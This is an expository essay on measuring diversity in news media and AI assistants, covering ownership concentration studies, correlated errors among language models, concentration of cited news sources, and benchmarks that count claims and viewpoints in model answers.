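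Ho and Quinn (2009), in *The Role of Theory and Evidence in Media Regulation and Law*, replied that American courts require the FCC to show evidence for its rules, and that Baker relied on a few anecdotes. They pointed out that engineers use measurements to judge whether a nuclear plant is safe. Baker's argument is still a good reason to count owners as a measure of how widely power is spread, but it doesn't show how many viewpoints people hear.

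### Copied articles and shared news choices

An owner can save more money by sharing news reports than by sharing opinions. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, two publishers merged in 2013 to form Mediahuis, which then owned four of the region's seven paid dailies. *Nieuwsdiversiteit in Mediahuiskranten flink afgenomen tussen 2013 en 2018* (Hendrickx, Ranaivoson and Ballon, 2020) compared 3,101 articles from one week in 2013 and one week in 2018. The share that also appeared in another Mediahuis paper rose from 38.1% to 50.8%. The related journal article, *Why and how higher media concentration equals lower news diversity* (2019), gives the 2013 figure as 36% and reports that copying became easier because the company employed fewer journalists and its papers shared one content management system.

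The shared portion of political news, however, fell from 43.1% to 24.9%, while that of sports news rose from 51.4% to 70.4%. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest that a merger condition set by the Belgian competition authority may explain the difference. It required each paper to keep its own full-time head of political or regional news. This explanation is plausible, but two weeks of news are a small sample, and one big political story in either week could have changed the result.

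The condition expired in October 2018. Hendrickx and Van Remoortere (2023), in *Newspaper Ownership, Democracy and News Diversity*, used software to look for near-identical articles among 658,493 hard news items from the group's two largest papers. Total overlap between the papers fell slightly, from 4.22% in 2018 to 3.94% in the first half of 2021. But in *De Standaard*, the more upmarket paper, the share of articles that matched one in the popular *Het Nieuwsblad* rose from 14.1% to 19.0%. This rise barely affected the total because *Het Nieuwsblad* published about three quarters of the articles. The software did not sort articles by topic, so the study can't show whether political coverage became more alike after the condition expired.

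Most research on ownership in American television has looked at Sinclair, which produces some segments centrally and requires all its stations to broadcast them. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found in 2019 that stations Sinclair had bought replaced local politics with national politics and framed it more conservatively, as Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi recount in *Media Consolidation* (2026). After one purchase in 2017, the share of the stations' news devoted to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, relative to rival stations in the same markets.

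Martin and colleagues asked whether other large owners do the same. They compared the change in coverage at stations after a purchase with the change at other stations in the same market over the same period. Sinclair reduced coverage of local events by about 10%. Nexstar, an owner of similar size, increased it by about as much, and Gray, the third large owner, had no significant effect. An index of owners would have recorded the same change whether Sinclair or Nexstar bought a station.

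Sinclair's purchases had no detectable effect on news ratings, even though its stations carried less local news and more advertising. This is a problem for Steiner's model, in which viewers stop watching when they don't get what they want. If viewers stay anyway, an owner can follow its own preferences in choosing what to air.

The largest of these studies covers 1,364 American news websites from 2018 to 2026. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, recorded which events the sites covered, which other sites they linked to and which stories they put on their front pages. Simply counting shared stories would have been misleading, because sites with different owners also cover the same hurricane or use the same Associated Press report. Carragher and Carley therefore separated what an outlet shares only with its sister outlets from what it shares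 with everyone:

EI = 1 − U / I

EI is the outlet's editorial independence. I is how much the choices of all other outlets reveal about this outlet's choices, and U is the part that only its sister outlets reveal. If I is 0.5 and U is 0.1, EI is 0.8.

Pairs of outlets with the same owner shared 20 times as much information about which events they covered as they would have if ownership had made no difference. The figure was 40 times for front pages and about twice for links. These multiples are large partly because unrelated sites have so little in common. Even when two outlets shared both an owner and a television network, one outlet's choice of events typically contained only about 12% of the information in the other's.

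The evidence on purchases is stronger because it follows the same outlets over time. Within six months, 54% of acquired outlets had a lasting fall in independence, compared with 26% of similar unsold outlets. Television stations that changed owners closed about three quarters of the gap between their coverage and their new owner's in the same period, but the gap did not close when a deal failed.

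An outlet that covers exactly what every other outlet covers still gets a high independence score, so EI does not measure variety. A purchase also did not significantly change how closely an outlet's choices followed those of outlets with the same political leaning. Across all the websites, variety in coverage stayed roughly constant from 2018 to 2026, despite the mergers.

### Why the studies reach different results

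Researchers still disagree about whether concentration reduces the diversity of news. Hendrickx and Van Remoortere list three studies that found a negative effect and three that found none. Much of the disagreement probably arises because researchers measure different things. Two newspapers can print the same match report and still disagree about the government, so a study of copied articles and a study of editorials can reach opposite conclusions about the same merger. Newspapers have less reason to copy editorials than match reports, because copying an editorial saves little time and may offend readers who chose the newspaper for its politics.

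Viewpoint diversity also depends on how an owner organizes its newsrooms, which the number of owners does not determine. The Atlanta papers merged their editorial boards, Mediahuis had to keep its political editors separate, and Sinclair distributes political segments centrally.

The medium can determine which connection between outlets matters. A local station in the United States may belong to one company and carry the programmes of a network, such as ABC, run by another. Carragher and Carley found that stations' websites resembled those of stations with the same owner, but their broadcasts resembled those of stations on the same network. Grouping stations only by owner would have missed most of the similarity between their broadcasts.

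Common ownership is fairly good evidence that newspapers and television outlets share stories, but weak evidence that they share positions. With AI assistants, the concern is instead that those from separately owned companies may give similar answers.

### How models from different companies come to agree

Developers train their models on much of the same text, since they all have access to the same public web, encyclopedias and digitized books. If most of the available writing on rent caps makes the same three arguments, every model will learn those three.

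A developer may also train its model on answers written by another company's model, because this is cheaper than paying experts to write examples. The new model then learns the other model's habits along with its knowledge. The same thing can happen by accident, because people post AI-written text on the web and developers collect it.

Preference tuning is another possible cause. In this stage of training, raters, who may be people or other models, compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If raters at several companies all reward cautious, evenly balanced answers, the companies' models will become more alike even if the companies have no contact. Commercial pressure could also make models more alike, because developers, like Steiner's rival stations, may all design their main assistant for the largest group of users and neglect the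 same minority.

Developers publish little about how they train their models, so nobody outside the companies can say how much each cause contributes. Researchers can still measure how often the finished models agree.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement alone is poor evidence of a common influence, because two good models will both give Paris as the capital of France. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If models picked wrong options at random, two of them would agree a third of the time, but they agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

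Having the same developer made little difference to how often two models chose the same wrong answer. In the first dataset, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so in about 60% of cases, and coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. By the same estimates, the figure would be about 74% for two models from different companies that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average. As companies improve their models, the remaining mistakes may become more alike.

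Counting companies can overstate the number of independent models. A model from Google and a model from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unqualified, so the gap may not all be due to error. Still, applicants whom one model ranked low gained much less than expected from applying to an employer that used a different model.

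Comparing models with random guessing probably exaggerates how much they influence each other. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had no contact with each other would also tend to choose them. If the answer key is wrong, models that are correct will appear to share an error. Agreement also varies greatly between questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions. If they had guessed randomly, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

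*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still appeared to share some confident mistakes. But the sample was small, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

All these questions have a correct answer. Shared mistakes are a reason to doubt that the models are independent, but they don't show that the models would take the same side on a policy question such as rent caps.

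### Agreement on political questions

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring viewpoints. It had 19 leading models answer the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates. On average, two models agreed on 92.3% of the questionnaire, while politicians from the same party agreed with one another on 88.6%.

The models differed much more when they voted on 48 actual Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of them (97.9%) and Grok in only 29 (60.4%), so the two models must have voted differently on at least 18. Grok voted yes only three times, and a model from the French company Mistral only eight times. If the referendums took place before a model's training ended, it may match the public partly because the results were in its training data, but that would not make the models' votes any more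 alike.

From the questionnaire alone, the companies' models would have seemed nearly interchangeable. Their votes on the referendums suggest that at least two companies' models differed from the rest, though a strong tendency to vote no is not necessarily a coherent political viewpoint.

An average can also hide disagreement on a single question. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), nine American and Chinese models rated the positions of political groups, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. Each model's ratings correlated with the others' at 0.85 to 0.90 on average, and a model's country of origin made no clear difference. But when the models rated support for "the regime" by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024, five gave scores near −10 and four gave scores between +7 and +8. They agreed on the facts but differed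 over which government counted as the regime. Because the models were describing other people's positions, even complete agreement would not have meant that they held the same political views.

### Can providers stand in for viewpoints?

Rao's quadratic entropy can put the Swiss results on the same scale as a count of companies. If the dissimilarity between two models is the share of questions on which they disagree, the effective number of models is 1.04 for two average models on the questionnaire and at least 1.23 for GPT-5.4 and Grok on the referendums. It would be about 1.33 for two models that voted at random.

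The number of companies, like the number of outlets, sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the number of viewpoints. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that, on creative tasks, models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, so adding another company may add less variety than adding another person.

A count of providers remains useful for Baker's purpose. If five companies run the main assistants, none of them can change every answer by itself, as a sole provider could, even if all the answers are currently alike. Anyone using the count for this purpose should first check which companies run their own models.

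Counting providers does not show how a change of ownership affects the answers assistants give. If the developer of a widely used assistant bought Grok, the number of providers would fall by one whether the buyer left Grok as it was, retrained it to match its own assistant, or made it more distinctive. A researcher would have to ask both assistants the same political questions before and after the purchase to find out which had happened.

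## Counting the news sources that assistants use

When an assistant searches the web, it usually leaves a list of the pages it found or cited. Researchers can calculate how concentrated the news outlets on those lists are, as regulators do for newspapers in a market. Several research groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Some found that assistants relied heavily on a few outlets and others found very little concentration, partly because they pooled the answers differently and used different baselines.

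### A test with news from Latin America

Kerche and colleagues compared language models with ordinary search engines in nine Latin American countries. They used GDELT, a database of worldwide news coverage, to select 1,901 events from the news of April and May 2025, including both heavily reported and little-noticed ones. For each event, a language model wrote one question that a person might type, such as where a truck robbery on the highway to Puebla took place.

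Kerche and colleagues put the questions to four models with web search (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar) and to Google, Bing and Yahoo. They simulated four kinds of user. A "local" asks from inside the country in its main language, and a "tourist" asks from there in English. A "diaspora" user asks from the United States in the country's main language, and a "foreigner" asks from there in English. The systems answered 49,207 requests with pages from 8,834 websites, and the analysis covered only the news outlets among them.

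To measure concentration, Kerche and colleagues calculated how often different answers rely on the same outlets. Pick two answers at random, then pick one outlet at random from each. The chance that the two outlets are the same is the collision probability:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ≠ⱼ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

Here n is the number of answers with at least one news outlet, |Sᵢ| is the number of outlets in answer i, and |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| is the number of outlets in both answers i and j. The effective number of outlets is 1/C, just as the effective number of firms in a market is 1/HHI.

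Suppose three answers about Brazil cite Reuters and *Folha*, Reuters and *O Globo*, and Reuters and *Estadão*. Any two answers share only Reuters, so one of the four ways to pick an outlet from each gives a match. C is therefore 1/4, and the effective number is 4. The HHI of all six citations together would give an effective number of 3, because it also compares each answer with itself. With hundreds of answers, the difference is small.

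The measure describes variety across answers, not within a single answer. The effective number is 10 for a model that cites the same ten outlets every time, and 100 for a model that cites one outlet per answer but rotates evenly among a hundred, even though each user of the second model sees only one outlet.

### Narrower in English, mixed in local languages

The table gives the effective number of outlets for locals and foreigners, first for questions about the same country and then for all nine countries together.

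| System | Local, same country | Foreigner, same country | Local, all countries | Foreigner, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | 33.9 | 13.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | 46.9 | 118.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | 127.6 | 48.0 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 147.5 | 67.1 |
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 124.0 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | 142.5 | 127.5 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | 156.2 | 132.5 |

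When foreigners or tourists asked in English about a single country, every model drew on fewer effective outlets than every search engine. The same was true across all countries, except that Perplexity came close to the search engines.

For local users asking in local languages, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity drew on a narrower range of news outlets than Google, Bing and Yahoo. Claude and Grok drew on a broader range than Google. But for questions about the same country, they scored lower than Bing and Yahoo, although Grok's score was too close to Yahoo's to separate them. A local user who switched from Google, the most widely used search engine, to Grok would probably have got news from a wider range of outlets.

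The gap in English comes mostly from the search engines. Google's effective number for a single country rose from 24 for locals to 80 for foreigners asking in English, while Grok's rose only from 42 to 45.

Kerche and colleagues also measured the share of outlets that came from the country in the question. For local users, this share averaged 41.3% across the search engines. It was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 lower for Claude, 9.5 lower for Grok and 11.6 lower for Perplexity. GPT-4o mini showed no significant reduction when compared with Google alone. The differences followed no consistent pattern for other kinds of user. For example, GPT-4o mini gave tourists 5.9 points more domestic news than the search engines did, while Grok gave them 7.6 points less.

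The two measures can rank the models in opposite orders. For local users, GPT-4o mini had the fewest effective outlets but the smallest loss of domestic news, while Grok had the most effective outlets and a loss of almost ten points. The effective number of outlets would not change if every Peruvian newspaper in the answers were replaced by a different American one.

### How the design affects the comparison

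The study appeared in November 2026 but tested older models. Its Claude model dates from October 2024, although Kerche and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to help write their analysis code. They accessed the models through programming interfaces, whose settings can differ from those of the assistants most people use. GPT-4o mini and Perplexity searched the web for every question, whereas Claude and Grok searched only when the model triggered a search. The study is therefore good evidence that source variety depends on language, location and system, but weak evidence about the size of the gap today.

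A bigger problem for comparing the models is that Kerche and colleagues could not collect the same data for each one. For Claude, Grok and Perplexity, they counted every page that the search retrieved, whether or not the answer cited it. For GPT-4o mini, they counted only the cited pages because they could not see which pages the search had retrieved.

This difference could be very large. Suppose a model retrieves ten outlets for each question, always including Reuters and nine that it never retrieves again, and then cites only Reuters. Its effective number is 1 if the researcher counts cited outlets, but 100 if the researcher counts retrieved outlets, because any two answers then share one outlet out of ten and C is 1/100. GPT-4o mini's low scores may partly reflect this difference.

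*Robo-Reporters* (2026) tested four kinds of AI agent as gatekeepers of news. Each kind cited an average of between 2.5 and 4.2 sources, but the agent based on Claude consulted 15 on average. The researchers could not track what the other three consulted. Retrieved pages are the better measure of what could have influenced an answer, though citations better show which outlets gain visibility.

For the search engines, Kerche and colleagues kept only the first ten results, because people rarely look further. A longer list would probably have included more obscure outlets and raised the search engines' scores. But many people open only one or two results near the top, so the outlets they read could be much less varied than the ten on the page. The study compares what the systems offer, and measuring exposure would also require data on what users open.

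The domestic share also depends on which country each event is assigned to. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involved more than one country. One sample question filed under Mexico asks about weekend entertainment in the Quad Cities in the American Midwest, for which Mexican newspapers would be unlikely sources. But this problem affects both search engines and models, so it matters more for the 41.3% figure than for the differences between systems.

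### Three countries with little apparent concentration

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) takes a broader approach. The center, an independent research organisation, announced the project under the name *AI Pluralism Monitor*. It chose ten countries for the first phase and has published results for Romania, Hungary and Spain.

For the Hungarian study, the center asked the free versions of ten assistants 20 questions about politics, the economy, rights, culture and the media, in English and Hungarian. It reworded each question about 8,000 times and archived about 320,000 answers, but the published percentages come from a coded sample of 400 runs. In those runs, the assistants used or cited a source 4,435 times.

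The websites of the European Union's institutions, which the Media and Journalism Research Center counted as one source, were cited most often, with 4.7% of citations. Reuters had 3.7% and Wikipedia 2.7%. Telex, the most-cited Hungarian newsroom, came fourth with 2.4%. In Spain, the center found that *El País* led with 4.9% and that the top three sources together had 10.2%. In its Romanian study, the top source had about 4% and the top three about 11%.

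The published Hungarian shares imply an HHI between about 65 and 135, far below any threshold in merger policy. But those shares combine ten assistants, and ChatGPT's citations were much more concentrated. European Union institutions supplied 16.2% of ChatGPT's citations and Reuters 14.5%. Its effective number of sources was between about 15 and 19, compared with 76 to 152 for all ten assistants combined.

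The combined figure also gives more weight to assistants that provide more citations. Mistral's assistant supplied about 17% of all citations and ChatGPT about 12%, although far more people use ChatGPT. The FCC, by contrast, gave every television station the same weight regardless of its audience.

Combining topics also raises the apparent variety. If an assistant answered every question about football from one newspaper and every question about the budget from one ministry, the combined effective number of sources could be 2 even though nobody saw more than one source on either subject. In Hungary, European Union institutions received 4.7% of citations overall but 16.1% of those on society, rights and the environment. A researcher who wants to know whether people see several sources on one issue should calculate the index separately for each issue.

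The comparison between languages shows that a concentration index reveals little about which sources people get. The ten leading sources received similar shares of citations for questions in Hungarian (23.2%) and English (26.8%), but Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations for Hungarian questions and only 3.7% for English ones. The Media and Journalism Research Center plans a pluralism indicator that will also cover reliance on foreign and state-aligned sources, which would capture some of what the concentration figure leaves out.

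### Why two measures of concentration disagree

Several other audits use the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when every cited outlet receives the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 when one outlet receives nearly all of them.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from conversations that real users had with models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% led to news outlets. The results for those news citations were:

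| Developer | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 20 outlets | Number of outlets cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 67.3% | 707 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 28.5% | 1,430 |
| Google | 0.69 | 31.9% | 881 |

Perplexity's models had a higher Gini coefficient than Google's, but their top 20 outlets received a smaller share of citations. Yang explains that Perplexity's models cited far more outlets, many of them only once or twice. These rarely cited outlets raise the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, even though they add variety.

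The Gini coefficient can be misleading because it can rise when an assistant cites more outlets. If an assistant cites ten outlets ten times each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the effective number of outlets based on the HHI is 10. If it then cites 90 more outlets once each, the effective number rises to 33, but the Gini coefficient also rises, to 0.43, which looks like greater concentration. The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor way to compare systems unless they cite about the same number of outlets.

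OpenAI's models have the most concentrated news citations by both measures. Reuters supplied 22.8% of them and the Associated Press 12.2%. The shares Yang lists imply an HHI of about 800 and an effective number of about 12 outlets. The US merger guidelines would classify a market with that HHI as unconcentrated, although these two news agencies supplied more than a third of the citations.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found the highest concentration in ChatGPT, with a Gini coefficient of 0.648 across the websites it cited, compared with 0.492 for Microsoft's Copilot. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's AI summaries in Chinese cited 15.0 different websites on average and Google's cited 18.6. But one website received 27.1% of Baidu's citations, while Google's leading website received 6.6%. Each Baidu summary looked almost as well sourced as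 a Google one, and the repetition was visible only across many summaries.

### Citations compared with web traffic

The outlets people already visit could serve as a baseline for these figures. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared the HHI of five AI systems' citations with the HHI of web traffic to the same news outlets in up to 76 countries. The citation data came from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Its questions are mostly in English, and it does not publish the full set.

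In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for every system. The ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. When Carragher and Carley grouped the outlets by owner, as a media regulator would, the ratios fell to between 1.11 and 1.79. A second dataset, from the platform that Yang used, pointed in the same direction but was too small for firm conclusions.

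Some of this difference may be unavoidable. Carragher and Carley note that AI systems cite few sources by design, and a small number of citations raises the HHI even without favouritism. Suppose an assistant picks outlets at random in proportion to their traffic, in a country where traffic has an HHI of 1,700. With 100 citations, the expected HHI is about 1,780. With 10, it is 2,530, about 1.5 times the HHI of the traffic. Randomly sampling the traffic data down to the number of citations would show how much of the gap remains.

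Carragher and Carley also estimated what would happen if all search traffic to American news sites passed through Google's AI Overviews and followed their citations. Concentration by owner would rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. This usefully puts AI systems and mergers on the same scale, but the assumption is strong. They cite an estimate that people click only about one AI citation in twenty, so readers who leave Google's results page may not spread across outlets as the citations do.

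The systems' rankings of outlets were also more alike than their shared preference for popular websites would explain. The median correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, whereas traffic alone would predict about 0.26. Yang had found larger differences between developers. On a similarity scale from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (identical shares), models from the same developer scored at least 0.82, and models from different developers at most 0.58. The results are compatible because Yang's scale depends mainly on the most-cited outlets, while a rank correlation gives weight to the whole list. Assistants can differ in the outlets they cite most and still rarely cite many of the same small outlets.

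### Answers with no sources to count

All of these studies depend on the assistant listing its sources. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested what happens without such a list by turning off web search and asking models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories. For stories that predated the end of the models' training, 74% of the answers showed at least some knowledge of the event. Of those answers, 92% named no source.

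An index that leaves out answers without sources covers only part of an assistant's output. If the assistant searches for news but answers questions about rent caps from its training, the index will cover the news and miss much of the political argument. Counting all unsourced answers as a single outlet would be no better, since the training data may include thousands of publications.

Even when assistants search, the count depends on whether the researcher includes links, names or both. With search turned on, 52% of the answers Bridgman and Owen collected linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When they asked for sources, between 74% and 97% of answers named one, depending on the model. A change in the question's wording could therefore look like a change in source variety.

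In the Hungarian study, Mistral's assistant named 518 different sources, the most of the ten assistants, but provided links for only 12.1% of its roughly 770 citations. A program that collected only links would have recorded fewer than 100 of those citations. In Spain, 14% of all runs and 70% of Gemini's runs contained no source that the reader could open.

Assistants can also credit the wrong outlet. *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, a Tow Center for Digital Journalism study for Columbia Journalism Review, found that the tools invented links and cited copied or syndicated versions of articles. Citing these copies can make the sources look more varied than they are. The problem appears to be common. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, journalists checked more than 3,000 answers and found serious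 sourcing problems in a third of them.

### Different sources with the same perspective

Counting websites can also hide reliance on one kind of source. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports on a study by Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI search and so benefits when publishers worry about their visibility. Searchable asked five AI services 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime. Because different areas have different police forces, an index based on the number of websites would show many separate sources, although nearly every answer drew on a police force's own account.

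A researcher could correct for this by grouping websites by type, such as police, councils, newspapers and campaign groups, before calculating the index. The result would show how much the assistant uses reporting by journalists who might question the official account. But a newspaper can also just repeat a police statement, so a source's type is only a rough guide to what the source contributes.

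Even a complete and correctly grouped list of sources would not show how the assistant used them. Suppose it retrieves two articles in favour of a rent cap and two against, then writes a paragraph that gives only the arguments against and cites all four. The number of sources is 4, the same as if the answer had set out both sides. To detect the omission, a researcher has to list the positions in the four articles and check which positions appear in the answer.

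## Counting claims and viewpoints in a model's answers

Researchers can't list the positions in a million answers by hand, so large studies use software, often another language model, to divide answers into units that can be counted. The unit may be a single claim, a topic, or a viewpoint that a group of people holds. Two studies of the same answers can reach opposite conclusions if they count different units.

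### From answers to claims

Wright and colleagues count factual claims. They started with a published collection of 1,000 request templates, such as "write me an essay about" a given topic. They kept the 479 that ask for information, leaving out requests for songs or outlines, and drew 200 at random. They gave every model all 200 requests on every topic, so the variety in a model's answers comes partly from the different requests and partly from chance.

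The language model Llama 3.1 70B then read each answer three sentences at a time and listed the separate claims about the topic. "The Berlin Wall went up in 1961 and divided families" would become two claims, one about the date and one about the families.

Wright and colleagues then grouped claims with the same meaning. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They used software that detects entailment, and put two claims in the same group only if each entailed the other. "The Wall fell in November 1989" entails "The Wall fell in 1989", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these count as different claims. To save time, the software compared each claim only with the six most similar earlier ones.

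A simpler method is to group claims by the similarity of their text, using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. But contradictory claims can have very similar text. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. When Wright and colleagues grouped claims by similarity alone, the average rating of how well the claims in a group belonged together fell from 4.17 to 3.48 on a five-point scale, but the software missed fewer matches.

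Finally, they calculated each model's Hill-Shannon diversity on each topic, at equal sample coverage. The study covered 155 topics and 27 models from four families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. Thirty of the topics were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. The models produced 1.7 million answers containing 70 million claims, or about 41 per answer.

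### More varied than before, less varied than the web

Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effective number of claims per topic was more than five times as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, released a year earlier. These results conflict with the *Artificial Hivemind* study, which compared whole answers and found them persistently similar.

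Every model produced fewer effective claims per topic than a baseline of web pages. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, while the first 40 pages in a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The typical model scored about 940. Giving models paragraphs from the top 20 search results raised this to about 1,600, roughly half the figure for the web pages.

Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Without retrieval, small models produced an estimated total of about 1,130 effective claims, medium ones about 910 and large ones about 720. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material. Small models may also make more mistakes, and each distinct mistake counts as another claim. The study did not score accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

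The number of claims also doesn't show whose knowledge they represent. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones. The reverse wasn't true for any country. Retrieval generally increased the variety of claims more for countries whose search results were more varied.

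### Is the web a fair comparison?

Forty web pages may have 40 authors, while each model is a single system. A columnist who wrote 200 pieces about democracy would also repeat herself, so some gap in variety between web pages and a model's answers is unsurprising.

The comparison is fair if the concern is that people who used to read different websites will all ask the same assistant. One system would then replace many authors, and the public as a whole would see fewer claims. The comparison can't show whether a model is narrower than a person, because that requires many texts by one writer. To find out whether AI assistants as a group are narrower than the web, a researcher should pool answers from several companies' models, because a person can consult more than one.

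The gap also doesn't show what an individual loses. Wright and colleagues limited answers to 2,100 tokens (words or fragments of words), close to the length of the median web page. Someone who reads one answer instead of one page therefore reads about the same amount, and might encounter more claims or fewer.

Each model received 200 different requests about a topic, but Google received only the topic's name. This favours the models, because more varied searches would have found more varied pages. Including 40 search results favours Google, because few people read that many. The statistical adjustment also favours the models slightly. The web pages had lower sample coverage than the models' answers, and Wright and colleagues did not reduce the models' samples to match, so the true gap is probably larger than 18.7%.

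The baseline can also change. If websites publish more text written by language models, search results could become less varied, and the gap would close without any improvement in the models. A researcher who repeats the study should keep the January 2026 pages as a second baseline.

Another option is to also compare people with each other. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* measures how much of the range of human writing the models' texts cover, and compares this with how much a separate set of human texts covers. The models covered much less, mostly because they missed unusual responses. This is a better test of whether a model is narrower than people are, since even a new group of people would not reproduce everything an earlier group wrote.

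### Letting people define the viewpoints

A model's answers can contain a thousand different claims about rent caps, all of them against the caps. To count viewpoints directly, a researcher needs a list of the viewpoints people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained such lists from 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, ethnicity and party. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about subjects such as religion, work and relationships.

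Each person answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. They wrote a short statement of their view and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. They also read answers from eight models and rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

Software then grouped people who had voted alike. Nobody had to decide in advance which viewpoints existed or whether two differently worded statements meant the same thing. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflect real differences, although they overlap. A viewpoint counts as represented if the people in its group give the answer an average rating of at least 4:

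Coverage = viewpoints represented / all viewpoints found

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all 60 questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3) to about 0.41 (DeepSeek V3) and averaged 0.39. Only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would score 0.17. If a viewpoint counts as represented when any of the eight models represents it, the score is 0.69, so a person who consulted all eight would see many more viewpoints, but still not all of them.

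The maximum score of 1 is hard to reach because the political questions produced almost ten groups on average, and one produced 19, among roughly 60 people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not ask participants to rate essays by human writers, so we don't know whether a good journalist would score 0.4 or 0.8. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from 0.39 that models are unusually narrow.

Another difficulty is that every viewpoint has the same weight, however few people hold it. One question in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* asks whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions. Forty-nine people wanted strict rules, eight wanted none, and three wanted rules that also protected the economy. The published shares imply that a fourth group had one member. OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the group of 49 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick only the group of three, but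 both scored 0.25.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a version weighted by the size of each group, in which o4-mini scores 0.80 on this question and Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.05. Across all questions, the average weighted score was 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored below that, so they often failed to satisfy even the largest group. This may be partly because members of a large group rate the same answer differently, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

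### Coverage and perceived neutrality

An answer can seem neutral without representing many viewpoints. Seven of the eight models were also included in an earlier study, in which Americans judged whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. On the 15 questions that the two studies shared, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, but the earlier study ranked it the second most slanted model.

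Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral because it omits all strong opinions, while one that includes them may seem biased. This is plausible, but a correlation of that size among only seven models could easily be due to chance. The result is evidence that coverage and perceived neutrality can differ, but weaker evidence that improving one harms the other.

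*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality differently, as getting the most approval possible from people on opposing sides of an issue. An answer that refuses to discuss rent caps has no slant, but tenants and landlords may both find it useless. A developer who wants neutral answers must therefore choose between avoiding the appearance of bias and satisfying both sides, and neither goal guarantees that smaller groups will find their own views in the answers.

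### Reddit threads, book reviews and climate solutions

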